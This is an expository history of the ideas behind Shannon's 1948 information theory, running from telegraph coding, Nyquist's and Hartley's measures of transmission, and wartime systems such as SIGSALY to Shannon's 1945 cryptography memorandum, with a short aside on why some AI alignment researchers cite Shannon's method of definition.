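# Shannon's 1948 theory of information: what led to it, what it left out, and what alignment researchers draw from it

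## The engineers' problem and the terms needed to follow it

Information theory is the mathematical study of how far people can compress messages and how fast they can send them reliably over an imperfect line. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States, founded it with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which gave a general way to measure information without considering what messages mean. The theory began with a business question, and data compression, modems and mobile phones now rely on its results.

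Telegraph and telephone companies owned lines that had cost a great deal to build, and they wanted to know how much a given line could carry. If a line carried forty words a minute, that might be close to its limit, or a better code might double it. Testing new apparatus showed only what that apparatus could do. A full answer would need a unit of traffic that stayed the same whatever the language or code and, for each line, a maximum in that unit that good design could approach but never exceed. Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, came close to asking for this. In *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed*, Nyquist (1924) wrote that the engineer's task is to send the maximum amount of "intelligence" over a circuit within a given range of frequencies, without undue interference. But there was still no unit for measuring that amount. Pierce (1973), a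 former colleague of Shannon's, wrote in *The Early Days of Information Theory* that before 1948 nobody had successfully formulated the communication engineers' problem or found a measure for the commodity they dealt in.

Some AI alignment researchers now cite Shannon's answer as a precedent. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue goals that match what people want, and Taylor and colleagues (2016) warn that naive attempts to specify such goals formally usually end up rewarding behaviour nobody intended. These researchers see words like "agency" and "value" as being in the same position as "information" before 1948, in wide use but without a definition precise enough to build on. John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?*, takes one of his examples from Shannon's theory, and Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, claims to follow Shannon's method. A related term is "deconfusion",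 which Nate Soares (2018), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy statement *2018 Update*, explains as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

### Messages, signals and the Morse code

A message is what the sender wants the recipient to have, and a signal is what travels between them. In telegraphy, the message is a sequence of letters and the signal is a series of dots, dashes and pauses, each a period in which current flows or does not. A code is the rule for turning the message into the signal. The channel is the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires, a band of radio frequencies or a beam of light.

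The same message can be sent as very different signals. By the 1940s telegraph companies offered standard greetings for occasions such as anniversaries, and the operator sent a greeting of a sentence or two as a short sequence of numbers. This worked because both offices had the same list, so the numbers only had to identify one item on it. Shannon looked at all communication in this way. Engineers need to consider the whole set of possible messages from which the sender selects one. Since the designer cannot know in advance which one it will be, the equipment has to work for all of them.

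Samuel Morse's first plan for the telegraph also relied on a list. He meant to give each English word a number, which the receiving clerk would look up in a code book. His assistant Alfred Vail thought this tedious and preferred a separate signal for each letter. To keep the signals short on average, Vail needed to know which letters English uses most. According to an older account quoted in Futility Closet's *Case Work* (2017), he went to the newspaper office in Morristown, New Jersey, and worked this out from the type cases, since printers stock more type for the letters they use more often. Lundheim, in *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"*, dates the visit to 1837, while the Computer History Museum's *Morse code chart* page dates Vail's redesign to around 1840. It is uncertain how much of the final code was Vail's. Calvert (2026), in *The Electromagnetic Telegraph*, believes that Vail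 devised it, although Vail did not claim credit.

Morse code saves time by giving common letters shorter signals. If a dot lasts one unit of time, a dash three, and each gap inside a letter one, then E, a single dot, takes one unit, and W, a dot and two dashes, takes nine. A hundred letters of ordinary English contain about twelve Es and two Ws, which together take 30 units. If their signals were swapped, the same fourteen letters would take 110 units, and the whole text would take roughly a tenth longer to send.

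So telegraphers were exploiting the statistics of English, though not fully, a century before anyone had a theory of it. Nyquist counted an average of 8.26 time units per letter in American Morse, including spaces, against 6.14 in a code he built for comparison. Morse operators read by ear from a clicking sounder, so the code used only marks of clearly different lengths. A recording machine could have distinguished marks of one, two, three or more units, which would have made many more short signals available. Businesses had meanwhile moved back towards Morse's code book, using commercial codes in which a group of four or five letters stood for a common word or phrase.

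### Letter frequencies as probabilities

Vail's type cases gave him, roughly, a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. Shannon's paper has a toy example with five letters, A to E, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In a long text generated with these probabilities, A appears about four times as often as B.

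Letter frequencies don't show how letters in real text depend on their neighbours. U is not especially common in English, but after a Q it is almost certain. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. In a second toy language of Shannon's, with only the letters A, B and C, B makes up 16 of every 27 letters overall, but the probability of a B is 4/5 after an A and only 2/5 after a C. The probability that two successive letters are A and then B is the overall probability of an A times the conditional probability of a B after an A, which is 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/15.

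A random process that emits letters applies a rule of this kind repeatedly. Shannon's three-letter language can be produced with three urns of lettered balls. Urn A holds four Bs and one C. Urn B holds one A and one B. Urn C holds five As, four Bs and one C. You start with any letter, draw a ball from the urn with that letter, write down the letter on the ball, put the ball back, and go to the urn with the letter you just wrote. The result is an endless text with recognisable patterns. For instance, it never contains two As in a row, because urn A has no A in it.

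Shannon proposed to treat the source of any message, including written English, as a process of this type with far more elaborate tables. This is an idealisation, since people who send telegrams do not choose their words at random. Pierce remarks that the probabilities of English text are not knowable and do not exist in any precise sense, but he still judges the model a good description of how message sources behave. It also suits engineers, who must build the line before anyone has written the messages.

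### Smeared pulses, bandwidth and noise

On overhead wires, the speed of the operator's hand, perhaps along with the inertia of the receiving apparatus, limited how fast messages could be sent, and the line hardly ever did. Inventors looked for ways to let several operators share a wire. M. B. Farmer suggested in 1853 that they take turns in quick rotation, an idea that Émile Baudot made practical around 1878. Alexander Graham Bell tried giving each operator a different tone, and found the telephone more or less by accident while doing so.

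In a long undersea cable, by contrast, a short, sharp pulse comes out at the far end low and drawn out, and if the next one follows too soon the two run together. This was a serious problem for American Morse because some of its letters contained a space. C was two dots, a space and a dot. Electronics Notes' *The Evolution of Morse Code* explains that a long cable made that space nearly impossible to tell from the gap between two letters, so a C could be read as an I and an E. Operators therefore had to send slowly. On the first transatlantic cable, which worked for four weeks in 1858, one whole day's conversation was little more than operators at the two ends asking each other to slow down and whether they could read the signals. While the cable was being planned, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had explained mathematically how the spreading of pulses limits signalling speed, in terms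 of the cable's electrical resistance and capacitance. Lundheim calls this the first mathematical analysis of a communication channel.

Later engineers described the same limit in terms of frequency. A pulse of any shape is equivalent to a sum of steady oscillations, some slow and some fast, and its sharp edges come from the fast ones. A line that passes only slow oscillations therefore rounds off the edges. Bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies that a channel passes. For example, a telephone circuit that passes frequencies from 300 to 3,300 cycles per second has a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second. A narrower band makes each pulse last longer, so fewer distinct pulses fit into a second.

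According to Lundheim, engineers did not fully grasp bandwidth until around 1920. Early radio engineers commonly assumed that a transmitter worked at only one frequency. Older lines had no bandwidth in the strict sense, since their response fell off gradually towards the higher frequencies. Channels with definite edges arrived with the band-pass filter, which G. A. Campbell of the Bell System patented in 1917. Telephone companies needed filters to carry several conversations on one wire, each in its own band, without leakage between them.

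Noise is any disturbance that alters the signal in a way the receiver cannot predict. In Morse code, E is one dot and I is two, so a stray burst of current just after an E can turn it into an I. Conditional probabilities also describe noise. If a line loses one dot in a hundred at random, the probability of receiving a dot, given that the operator sent one, is 0.99.

For most of the nineteenth century, noise was a lesser worry than attenuation, the weakening of a signal with distance. A signal that travelled too far disappeared. The vacuum-tube amplifiers of about 1910 changed that, because an amplifier strengthens noise along with the signal. The important quantity is therefore the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If a signal arrives with 50 microwatts of power and 1 microwatt of noise, the ratio is 50. After a thousandfold amplification there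 are 50 milliwatts of signal and 1 milliwatt of noise, and the ratio is still 50, or a little less, because the amplifier adds some noise of its own. The term "signal-to-noise ratio" was in common use among communication engineers by the 1930s. According to Lundheim, researchers in the 1920s knew noise as a practical nuisance but set it aside when they looked for theoretical limits, treating it as one more imperfection of real equipment.

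### Logarithms and the bit

The number of possible signals is an awkward measure because it grows much faster than the time needed to send them. A teletype, a telegraph with a keyboard and printer, has 32 different characters. Two characters in a row allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and three allow 32,768. Each added character takes the same time to send but multiplies the number of combinations by 32. By this measure, two characters would seem to carry 32 times as much as one, though they take only twice as long to send.

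Logarithms remove the awkwardness. The logarithm of a number to base 2 is the power of 2 that equals it: 32 is 2⁵, so its logarithm is 5, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so its logarithm is 10. Where the counts multiply, the logarithms add:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

With a logarithmic measure, two characters carry twice as much information as one. Shannon gave this as a reason for preferring the logarithm, along with its mathematical convenience. He wrote that one feels two punched cards should have twice the storage capacity of one.

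With base 2 logarithms, the unit is the binary digit, or bit. Shannon credited the word "bit" to the statistician J. W. Tukey, and it first appeared in print in the 1948 paper. A relay, an electrically operated switch with two stable positions, can store one bit. Five relays together have 32 positions and store five bits, exactly enough for one teletype character. A wheel with ten positions stores about 3⅓ bits. These figures come from counting alone. Counting is too crude when some possibilities are more likely than others, as with E and W, so Shannon's entropy takes its place.

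### "Intelligence" without a unit

Engineers used none of this bookkeeping in 1920. Telegraphy was by then a mature trade, and improvements to the apparatus brought only small gains. Lundheim thinks it natural that engineers began to ask at this stage how close they were to a limit. They called what the line delivered "intelligence", in the old sense of news. In 1924 Nyquist still used "speed of transmission of intelligence" to mean the number of characters, such as letters and figures, that a circuit can transmit in a given time.

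That definition, like words per minute, measures the line, the code book and the customers' habits all at once. An office that adopts the numbered greetings delivers many more words per minute over the same wire, and a merchant with a good commercial code gets more business into each character. Such a figure cannot show how much of the result is due to the line, or whether a better code book would raise it again.

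Wentworth gives an example of a definition that sounds right but fails. An engineer building secure equipment worries that stray radio waves may reveal what goes on inside it. He might define "no leak" as zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal one. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, so it can miss other relations. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 on the radio knows that the internal signal is also 0.

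A better definition requires zero mutual information between the internal signal and the radio signal. Mutual information is a measure from Shannon's theory of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is provably zero only if the probabilities for the internal signal stay the same whatever the radio signal turns out to be. An eavesdropper then learns nothing about the internal signal from the radio signal by any method of analysis, including those nobody has thought of. This guarantee depends on the designer's assumptions, and a real box may leak in some way the designer never modelled. Wentworth argues that for mathematical concepts such as probability and information, proofs of this kind are usually the main reason to expect a definition to hold up in new situations.

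To support a measure of intelligence in the same way, the telegraph companies would have needed a proof that no code could send more of it through a given line than a certain limit, and that some code could reach that limit. In 1920 they did not yet have such a measure. Nyquist, in 1924, and Ralph Hartley, in 1928, were the first to propose one.

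## Nyquist and Hartley measure transmission, 1924–1928

Nyquist arrived at his measure while comparing telegraph equipment. *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* discusses how a telegraph company can choose the shape of the electrical pulses it sends and the code that turns letters into pulses. To compare the options, Nyquist divided the sending time into short equal intervals and called the part of the signal in each interval a "signal element". In Morse code, the letter A takes five elements, one for the dot, one for the gap and three for the dash.

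### The shape of a pulse

Telegraph circuits often shared a wire with telephone circuits, each in its own band of frequencies. A good pulse therefore had to arrive strongly and stay within its own band. Nyquist compared three pulse shapes: a rectangle, made by switching a battery on and off; half a sine wave; and a rectangle with its corners rounded off by a small electrical network.

When a line works near its top speed, pulses of different shapes come out with nearly the same shape. They differ only in size, which is proportional to the area under the voltage curve of the original pulse. The half sine wave has about 0.6 of the area of the rectangle, so it arrives weaker. The rectangle is stronger, but its sharp corners contain high frequencies that disturb other circuits. The rounded rectangle is almost as strong and disturbs them least, and Nyquist thought it the best choice in most cases.

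This contradicted George Squier, who had promoted sine waves for telegraphy since 1900. In one of Squier's systems the current never stopped alternating. A half wave one unit high meant a space, two units a dot, and three units a dash. Nyquist subtracted a steady wave two units high and showed that the small remainder held the whole message. The steady wave carried no intelligence, he argued, because its value at every moment was predictable and the receiving office could generate it locally. On a cable limited to 60 volts, it would have used 40 of them. In 1924 Nyquist used this connection between information and unpredictability only to argue against Squier's system. Shannon later made it exact.

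### More current values

A line that can only be on or off has two current values. Operators of undersea cables already used three: positive, negative and none. Nyquist wanted to know how much a company would gain from more values, and found

W = K log m

Here W is the speed of transmitting intelligence, and m is the number of current values the code uses. K is constant if the line sends a fixed number of signal elements per second.

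The derivation assumes that every character in a code has the same number of elements, n. With m current values, there are mⁿ different characters. Two codes are equivalent if they offer the same number of characters, so mⁿ is the same for both, and therefore so is n log m. This makes n inversely proportional to log m. A line that sends a fixed number of elements per second sends characters at a rate inversely proportional to n, and so directly proportional to log m.

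| Current values (m) | Elements needed to single out one of 16 characters | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | about 2.5 | 158 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 |
| 8 | about 1.3 | 300 |
| 16 | 1 | 400 |

Going from two current values to four doubles the speed from 100 to 200, because one four-valued element carries as much as two two-valued ones. Eight values raise it only to 300, and sixteen to 400, because each doubling adds just one more two-way choice per element. Nyquist concluded that a moderate increase in the number of current values was worth having, but that a large one brought little more.

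Nyquist also noticed a case that his formula did not fit exactly. A code with three current values and three elements per character has 27 characters, while one with two values and five elements has 32. The three-valued code sends characters 1.67 times as fast, but the formula gives 1.58. He explained that a character from the set of 32 represents more intelligence than one from the set of 27. This explanation goes beyond his own definition of speed, which only counts characters, because it treats intelligence as a quantity that a character can have more or less of. He gave that quantity no name or unit.

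In practice the gains could be larger than the formula suggests. Nyquist estimated that switching a circuit from ordinary Continental Morse to the three-valued cable version would let it carry about 2.2 times as much text. The extra current value accounted for a factor of 1.6, and giving up a code that operators could read by ear accounted for the remaining factor of 1.4.

### Two pulses per cycle

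The formula does not give the number of elements a line can send each second. Pierce credits Nyquist and Karl Küpfmüller with showing in 1924 that a definite signalling rate needs a definite bandwidth. Küpfmüller worked at Siemens & Halske in Berlin, and Bissell (2006) describes his results on transmission as parallel to Nyquist's. He studied how a filter's output builds up after a sudden change at its input. The output rises more slowly when the filter's band is narrower.

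Nyquist's 1924 paper assumes this dependence without quantifying it. His *Certain Topics in Telegraph Transmission Theory* (1928) shows that a line that passes frequencies from zero up to B cycles per second can carry at most 2B independent pulses per second. For example, a line that passes frequencies up to 3,000 cycles per second can carry at most 6,000 pulses per second.

The factor of two can be seen in the fastest-changing message, which alternates between on and off. Each on-off pair makes one cycle, so 6,000 pulses per second produce 3,000 cycles per second, the highest frequency the line passes. If the sender goes faster, the line blocks the alternation and the receiver gets only a steady current.

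Counting the values a sender can adjust gives a more general argument. Any signal that lasts one second is equivalent to a sum of oscillations at 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles per second, and the line passes only the first B of these. The sender can adjust the strength and timing of each one, and so controls about 2B numbers per second. The receiver cannot extract more independent values than that.

A line can reach the limit even though pulses sent at that rate overlap. After passing through an ideal line, a pulse has a central peak with ripples on both sides that cross zero every 1/(2B) seconds. If the sender spaces the pulses at this interval, all the others are at zero when one peaks, so a receiver that reads the line only at the peaks detects each pulse alone. According to *Some Extensions of Nyquist's Telegraph Transmission Theory* (1965), Nyquist's conditions for sending pulses without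 mutual distortion guided the design of data systems for many years.

Engineers also attached Nyquist's name to the sampling theorem, the converse of his result, by which 2B measurements per second are enough to rebuild a continuous signal with no frequencies above B. Language Log's *DSP in the Kentucky Derby* quotes doubts about the name, because Nyquist's figure is a signalling rate, not a sampling rate. In *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*, Ferreira and Higgins (2023) nevertheless credit him with laying the foundations for the minimal sampling rate.

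### Hartley leaves out the people

Ralph Hartley, another Bell engineer, wanted a single measure for telegraphy, telephony, picture transmission and television. He presented his proposal at a congress on Lake Como in September 1927. Hartley (1928), in *Transmission of Information*, calls "information" a very elastic word and starts from what people do when they communicate. The sender selects one symbol from a set that both parties know, and each selection rules out the alternatives. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruit and the last rules out other colours, while the size of the apples is left unspecified.

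Counting the alternatives was therefore natural, but their number depends on who is communicating. Two people without a common language have hardly any symbols to choose from. Hartley wanted a measure that did not vary with the users, so he set out to eliminate what he called "psychological factors".

Hartley imagined an undersea cable whose operator has a key with three positions, for positive voltage, negative voltage and none. A recorder at the far end traces the current on a tape. The operator could set the key to spell out a message, or a machine could set it according to which of three pockets a rolling ball falls into. If the cable is short, even someone who knows no Morse can read the key positions off the tape, and the random sequence is as easy to read as the message. As the cable gets longer, the trace blurs until nobody can read either.

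A trained operator would call the ball's sequence unintelligible. Hartley replied that this is only because the operator and the sender have given meanings to only some sequences. Operators with a different code might use exactly the sequences that these two never send. Similarly, a telephone system can carry one language as well as another. To rate the line, Hartley ignored interpretation, treated every selection as arbitrary, and considered only whether the receiver could tell one selection from another. Shannon later left meaning out for a similar engineering reason.

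### From counting to H = n log s

If a sender makes n selections from s symbols, there are sⁿ possible sequences. Hartley first considered using this number as the measure. He rejected it because, as with the teletype characters, it grows exponentially, while the amount the line has to transmit grows only in proportion to n. Each ten-word telegraph message is no harder to send than the one before. He conceded that a single "yes" or "no" after a long discussion can matter enormously, but he left this out as a psychological matter because he was measuring equipment.

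So he required the amount of information, H, to be proportional to the number of selections:

H = Kn

The constant K depends on s, since a choice among ten symbols should count for more than a choice between two. To find out how, he compared two systems, one with s₁ symbols and the other with s₂, and required that they carry equal information whenever they offer equal numbers of sequences. That is, whenever

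s₁^n₁ = s₂^n₂

it must also be true that

K₁n₁ = K₂n₂

Taking logarithms of the first condition gives n₁ log s₁ = n₂ log s₂. Both conditions can hold together only if K₁/log s₁ = K₂/log s₂, which makes K proportional to log s. The choice of logarithm base sets the size of the unit and absorbs any remaining constant. The result is

H = n log s = log sⁿ

For example, four selections from two symbols, two selections from four symbols and one selection from sixteen symbols each allow 16 sequences. With base-2 logarithms, each amounts to 4 units.

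Hartley tested the formula on Baudot's printing telegraph, in which each character consists of five selections between two current values. A character carries 5 log 2 when counted as five selections and log 32, the same number, when counted as one choice among the 2⁵ = 32 possible characters. Because both counts give the same answer, the formula overcomes the difficulty that Nyquist had met with his sets of 27 and 32.

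### Speech, pictures and bandwidth

The voice produces a continuously varying current that could follow infinitely many curves in any interval. Hartley argued that speech still carries finite information, because no speaker controls the curve with complete accuracy and any distortion makes similar curves indistinguishable. He therefore replaced the smooth curve with a series of steps, each taking one of a limited number of values. He compared this to riding a bicycle whose front wheel locks into only a few positions. The rider can still roughly follow a winding line, and how closely depends on the number of positions and how often the rider adjusts the wheel. Each adjustment is a selection, so the formula for telegraphy also applies to the telephone.

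In Hartley's account, the line limits the rate of selection because it stores energy and releases it late, so earlier symbols disturb later ones. He called this intersymbol interference. He worked out one case exactly, a resistor and a capacitor in series, which roughly represents a slow undersea cable. After each change of voltage, the current dies away at a rate given by the circuit's damping constant. If the sender uses more voltage levels, the leftover current from a large change is bigger compared with the smallest difference the receiver must detect, so the sender has to wait longer before the next selection. This wait is log s divided by the damping constant, where s is the number of levels. Since each selection carries log s, the information per second equals the damping constant, whatever s is. With 16 levels instead of 2, each selection carries four times as much information but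 takes four times as long. The speeds in Nyquist's table therefore apply only where extra levels do not slow the line down, a condition Nyquist had stated himself.

Most circuits were too complicated for an exact answer, so Hartley used a scaling argument. If an engineer halves every inductance and capacitance in a system and leaves the resistances alone, everything in it happens twice as fast. The sender can then make selections twice as often with the same pattern of interference. The highest frequency that the system passes also doubles. The maximum rate of information is therefore proportional to bandwidth, and the total amount is proportional to bandwidth multiplied by time. With Nyquist's limit of 2B pulses per second, a line used for T seconds allows 2BT selections, and so

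H = 2BT log s

Bandwidth and time can thus replace each other. A phonograph record of speech, played at half speed, needs half the bandwidth for twice as long. A picture consists of small squares, each in one of several distinguishable shades, and its information is the number of squares times the logarithm of the number of shades. Television needs about 16 pictures per second to avoid flicker. If each picture has 10,000 squares, that makes 160,000 selections per second, which by Nyquist's limit requires a bandwidth of at least 80,000 cycles per second. Hartley recommended using such calculations to check inventors' claims, since a system could not work if its messages needed more bandwidth and time than the lines provided.

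### Noise and unequal probabilities

Shannon names the papers of Nyquist and Hartley as the basis for his own and says he is adding the effect of noise and the savings made possible by the statistics of messages. Nyquist and Hartley both knew about noise. Nyquist wrote that the levels of current must be far enough apart that interference does not turn one into the next, so the available power limits their number. Hartley mentioned external interference at the outset but assumed it was absent. Neither put noise into a formula, so the engineer still had to supply the number of levels.

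The formulas set no maximum rate, because they don't limit the number of signal levels. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second would carry 6,000 bits per second with two levels, 24,000 with sixteen, and 120,000 with about a million. On a real line, interference limits the number of levels. If the voltage can range from 0 to 15 volts and interference can shift it by up to 1 volt either way, neighbouring levels have to be more than 2 volts apart. Only eight fit, so the line carries 18,000 bits per second.

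Even this repair assumes that interference never exceeds a known size. If a two-level line reverses one pulse in a hundred at random, the receiver gets about 60 wrong pulses per second and does not know which ones. Hartley's rule counts all 6,000 bits if the two levels are considered distinguishable and none if they are not, and both answers are wrong. In 1936 the radio engineer Edwin Armstrong found that a transmission could resist noise better if it used more bandwidth. If noise is left out, the extra bandwidth looks like waste. Pierce calls Hartley's logarithm very modern in retrospect but finds that it did little to solve the difficult problems of the time. He reports that he and Shannon both thought Nyquist's work more fruitful.

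Both men also knew that some letters are more common than others. Nyquist built his comparison codes with a frequency table from a military manual on ciphers. Hartley saw that an operator who keeps to the usual letter frequencies cannot choose long letters as often as short ones, and treated this as a reduction in the number of symbols available at some selections. He noted that in speech each word narrows the choice of the next, but he attributed this to interpretation and left it out. By treating every selection as arbitrary, he excluded the statistics of messages along with their meaning, although anyone can count letters without understanding the text.

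The cost shows up in a simple case. A railway signal box reports every minute that the track is either clear or blocked. It is clear nine times out of ten, and each report is independent of the last. By Hartley's formula, 1,000 reports amount to 1,000 bits. But the signalman can send the reports in pairs, with the code 0 for clear-clear, 10 for clear-blocked, 110 for blocked-clear and 111 for blocked-blocked. The four pairs have probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so the average length is

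0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29 binary digits per pair

The 1,000 reports then take about 645 digits, and the receiver can still recover every report. A railway that planned its line with Hartley's formula would pay for about 55 per cent more capacity than this code needs.

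## Wartime telephone research and the theory of secrecy, 1936–1945

In Hartley's formula, the information a line can carry is proportional to its bandwidth and to the time it is in use. By the end of the Second World War, engineers had three inventions that did not fit this formula. Frequency modulation used extra bandwidth to suppress noise. The vocoder sent intelligible speech in a fraction of the bandwidth that speech normally occupies. Pulse-code modulation also used extra bandwidth to improve quality, and did so much more efficiently than frequency modulation.

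### New exchange rates for bandwidth

In 1922 John Carson of the Bell System worked out which frequencies a radio wave occupies when it carries a message. The wave always seemed to occupy a band at least as wide as the message's own. A wider band lets more noise into the receiver, so engineers had good reason to keep it narrow.

Edwin Armstrong did the opposite with frequency modulation, in which the transmitter varies the frequency of the wave and keeps its strength constant. He let the frequency swing over a range much wider than the message's own bandwidth. Noise changes the strength of the wave, which the receiver ignores, and shifts its frequency only slightly. A larger deliberate swing makes that shift matter less. As long as the signal arrives well above the noise, doubling the swing roughly doubles the bandwidth and cuts the ratio of noise power to message power in the receiver's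 output to a quarter.

Homer Dudley of Bell Laboratories also challenged Carson's limit. He told Pierce that he had set out to overthrow the idea that communication needs at least the bandwidth of the message. His vocoder, short for "voice coder", works because the mouth and tongue move slowly, even though the sounds they shape vibrate fast. At the sending end, filters divide the voice into frequency bands and a circuit measures the power in each. Another circuit detects whether the sound is a hiss, like S, or has a pitch, and tracks the pitch if there is one. These measurements change slowly, so they fit into a narrow band. At the receiving end, they control a machine that produces artificial speech. By Hartley's measure, the vocoder discards most of the information in the telephone current, but the listener still understands the words.

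Pulse-code modulation turns speech into digits. The transmitter measures the speech current at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, and sends that level's number as a group of on-off pulses. With eight levels, for example, level 5 is sent as 101. The rounding, called "quantizing", adds a small permanent error, but the receiver only has to decide whether each pulse is on or off, and moderate noise rarely changes that decision.

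In pulse-code modulation, five pulses per measurement distinguish 32 levels. Ten pulses distinguish 1,024 but need twice the bandwidth. The steps are then 32 times smaller, which reduces the power of the rounding error about a thousandfold. In frequency modulation, doubling the bandwidth reduces noise power only fourfold. Pierce recalls that the larger gain intrigued engineers at Bell Laboratories, and that some of them thought pulse-code modulation was the technology of the future. The engineers now had two systems that traded bandwidth for noise reduction at very different rates, but no theory for determining whether another system could beat both.

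### SIGSALY

Bell's engineers combined the vocoder with quantizing in a secret telephone. At the start of the war, American and British leaders spoke across the Atlantic by radio through a scrambler called the A-3. A German station in the Netherlands was unscrambling the conversations as they took place, according to *The Start of the Digital Revolution* (Boone and Peterson, 2000), a history published by the US National Security Agency. Bell's engineers found about eighty patents for speech secrecy and judged them all inadequate. Their system, later called SIGSALY, went into service between the Pentagon and London on 15 July 1943. A terminal filled about forty racks and weighed 55 tons.

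SIGSALY used a vocoder with twelve channels, ten for the power in different frequency bands and two for pitch and hiss. Fifty times a second, it rounded the value in each channel to one of six levels. By Hartley's measure, that is 12 × 50 × log₂ 6, or about 1,550 bits per second. Rounding the speech current itself to six levels would have taken ten times as many bits, because Nyquist's limit implies 6,000 measurements per second for a band of 3,000 cycles. But the vocoder made speech sound worse. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories, admitted at the opening that the speech was somewhat unnatural and that listeners could not always recognise the speaker.

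Once speech is converted to digits, it can be enciphered in the same way as telegraph messages. Gilbert Vernam of AT&T had enciphered teleprinter messages by adding a key to them, symbol by symbol. This cipher is secure if the key is random and no part of it is used twice. In *Vernam, Mauborgne, and Friedman*, Bellovin reverses the usual account, arguing that Vernam most likely saw that the key must not repeat and that Joseph Mauborgne of the US Army may have suggested that it be random.

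SIGSALY numbered its six speech levels from 0 to 5 and added a random key value from the same range, subtracting 6 if the sum was 6 or more. If the speech level is 4 and the key is 5, the sum is 9 and the transmitter sends 3. The receiver subtracts the key, gets −2, adds 6 and recovers 4. An eavesdropper who intercepts the 3 learns nothing about the speech level, because each of the six levels gives 3 with exactly one key, and all six keys are equally likely.

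The random values came from the electrical noise of large vacuum tubes. Engineers recorded them on phonograph records, and couriers carried one copy to each end of the link. Each of the twelve channels used fifty key values per second, so a conversation used 600 per second. Each record lasted twelve minutes, and the operators destroyed it after use.

Shannon's part in SIGSALY is poorly documented. Boone and Peterson cite the historian David Kahn as saying that Nyquist and Shannon made important contributions, but give no details. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, wrote that a theorem of Shannon's was behind the system. This is doubtful as an account of the design, because Ralph Potter of Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on the basic scheme in September 1941, the year Shannon joined the staff, while Shannon's written proof about the kind of key it used dates from 1945.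 A blog post, *Bell Labs' Unsung Heros in the History of Computing*, repeats a project engineer's recollection that a "hot-shot kid from MIT" came in to try to break the code and never could. That account is late and second-hand, but it fits the dates. Most likely Shannon tested or analysed the security of a system that others had designed. Alan Turing approved the system for the British.

### Noise as a random process

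Hartley's formula requires a fixed maximum for the noise, but noise in real circuits has none. S. O. Rice, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, was working out the statistics of such noise. Electrical noise from the random motion of electrons follows the bell curve, so small disturbances are common and large ones rare, but no size is impossible. If the noise has a typical size (its root mean square) of a third of a volt, it exceeds one volt in either direction about three times in a thousand. A line with eight levels slightly more than two volts apart would therefore still make occasional mistakes. An engineer can use the bell curve to calculate how many, and can weigh accepting them against using fewer levels.

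Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, also treated the signal as random in a wartime report on how to predict a fluctuating quantity and separate it from noise. Engineers called the report the "Yellow Peril", after its yellow cover and, presumably, its difficult mathematics. He looked for the filter with the smallest average squared error over all the signals that might arrive, weighted by their probabilities. Shannon and his colleague Hendrik Bode later worked hard to put the results into a form they could use. Wiener's filter acts only on the received signal. A telephone company can also change the signal before sending it, as pulse-code modulation does, but Wiener's report did not give a theory of the best way to do that.

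According to Pierce, Thornton Fry, who headed the mathematicians at Bell Laboratories, told his colleague Brockway McMillan that he had called Shannon into his office and said that the work of Nyquist and Hartley was deficient because it ignored noise. Shannon did not recall the conversation. Fry may well have made the remark, but it is weak evidence of where the theory came from.

### Language as a source of probabilities

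Shannon (1945) first set out his ideas at length in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a confidential memorandum of more than a hundred pages dated 1 September 1945. In it he asked how much secrecy a cipher can provide against an enemy with unlimited time. Nyquist, Hartley and Pierce were on the distribution list.

Codebreaking depends on some texts being more likely than others, so Shannon treated a language as a random process, like the urns described earlier. He illustrated this with samples of imitation English. He thought the best samples were close enough to real English for many cryptographic purposes, since codebreakers mostly rely on patterns no longer than two or three words.

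Shannon also wrote that meaning "has significance only in its influence on these probabilities", and the theory can omit everything else about a language. Unlike Hartley, Shannon kept the statistics of language, including any effect that meaning has on them. If an army has just lost a bridge, the word "bridge" becomes more likely in that night's messages, and a codebreaker who guesses that it occurs in the text may be able to work out part of the key. The theory can represent this change in probabilities, but it cannot represent the difference between a true report about the bridge and an equally likely false one.

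To measure how uncertain someone is about an outcome with known probabilities, Shannon proposed

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. If all n outcomes are equally likely, H is log n, which is Hartley's measure. If one outcome is certain, H is zero. For the railway signal box that reports "clear" nine times out of ten, H is 0.47 bits per report. Hartley's measure gives one bit, and the signalman's code for pairs of reports needed 0.645 digits per report.

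Shannon gave an example of what the number means. Suppose an event is equally likely to come from either of two groups, one with 10³⁰ possibilities and the other with 10⁵⁰, and that the possibilities within each group are equally likely. A clerk who numbers the possibilities, starting with the smaller group, needs about 30 digits half the time and about 50 the other half. The average is about 40, which matches the result of the formula. Counting possibilities as Hartley did would give 50. Shannon did not yet call the quantity entropy, though he noted that formulas for entropy in physics contain the same expression. His units were "digits" for logarithms to base 10 and "alternatives", later called bits, for base 2.

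### A cipher as a set of possibilities

In 1941 the mathematician A. A. Albert defined a cipher as a single rule that turns messages into enciphered text. Shannon objected that this leaves little to do except classify rules. A single fixed rule provides no secrecy, because an enemy who knows it can reverse it. The message is protected by the possibility that the sender used a different key.

Shannon defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of each key. The sender picks a key, applies its transformation to the message and transmits the result. The receiver knows the key and reverses the transformation. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows everything except which key the sender picked. This assumption is pessimistic, but an army has to expect that spies, prisoners or captured equipment will eventually reveal its system.

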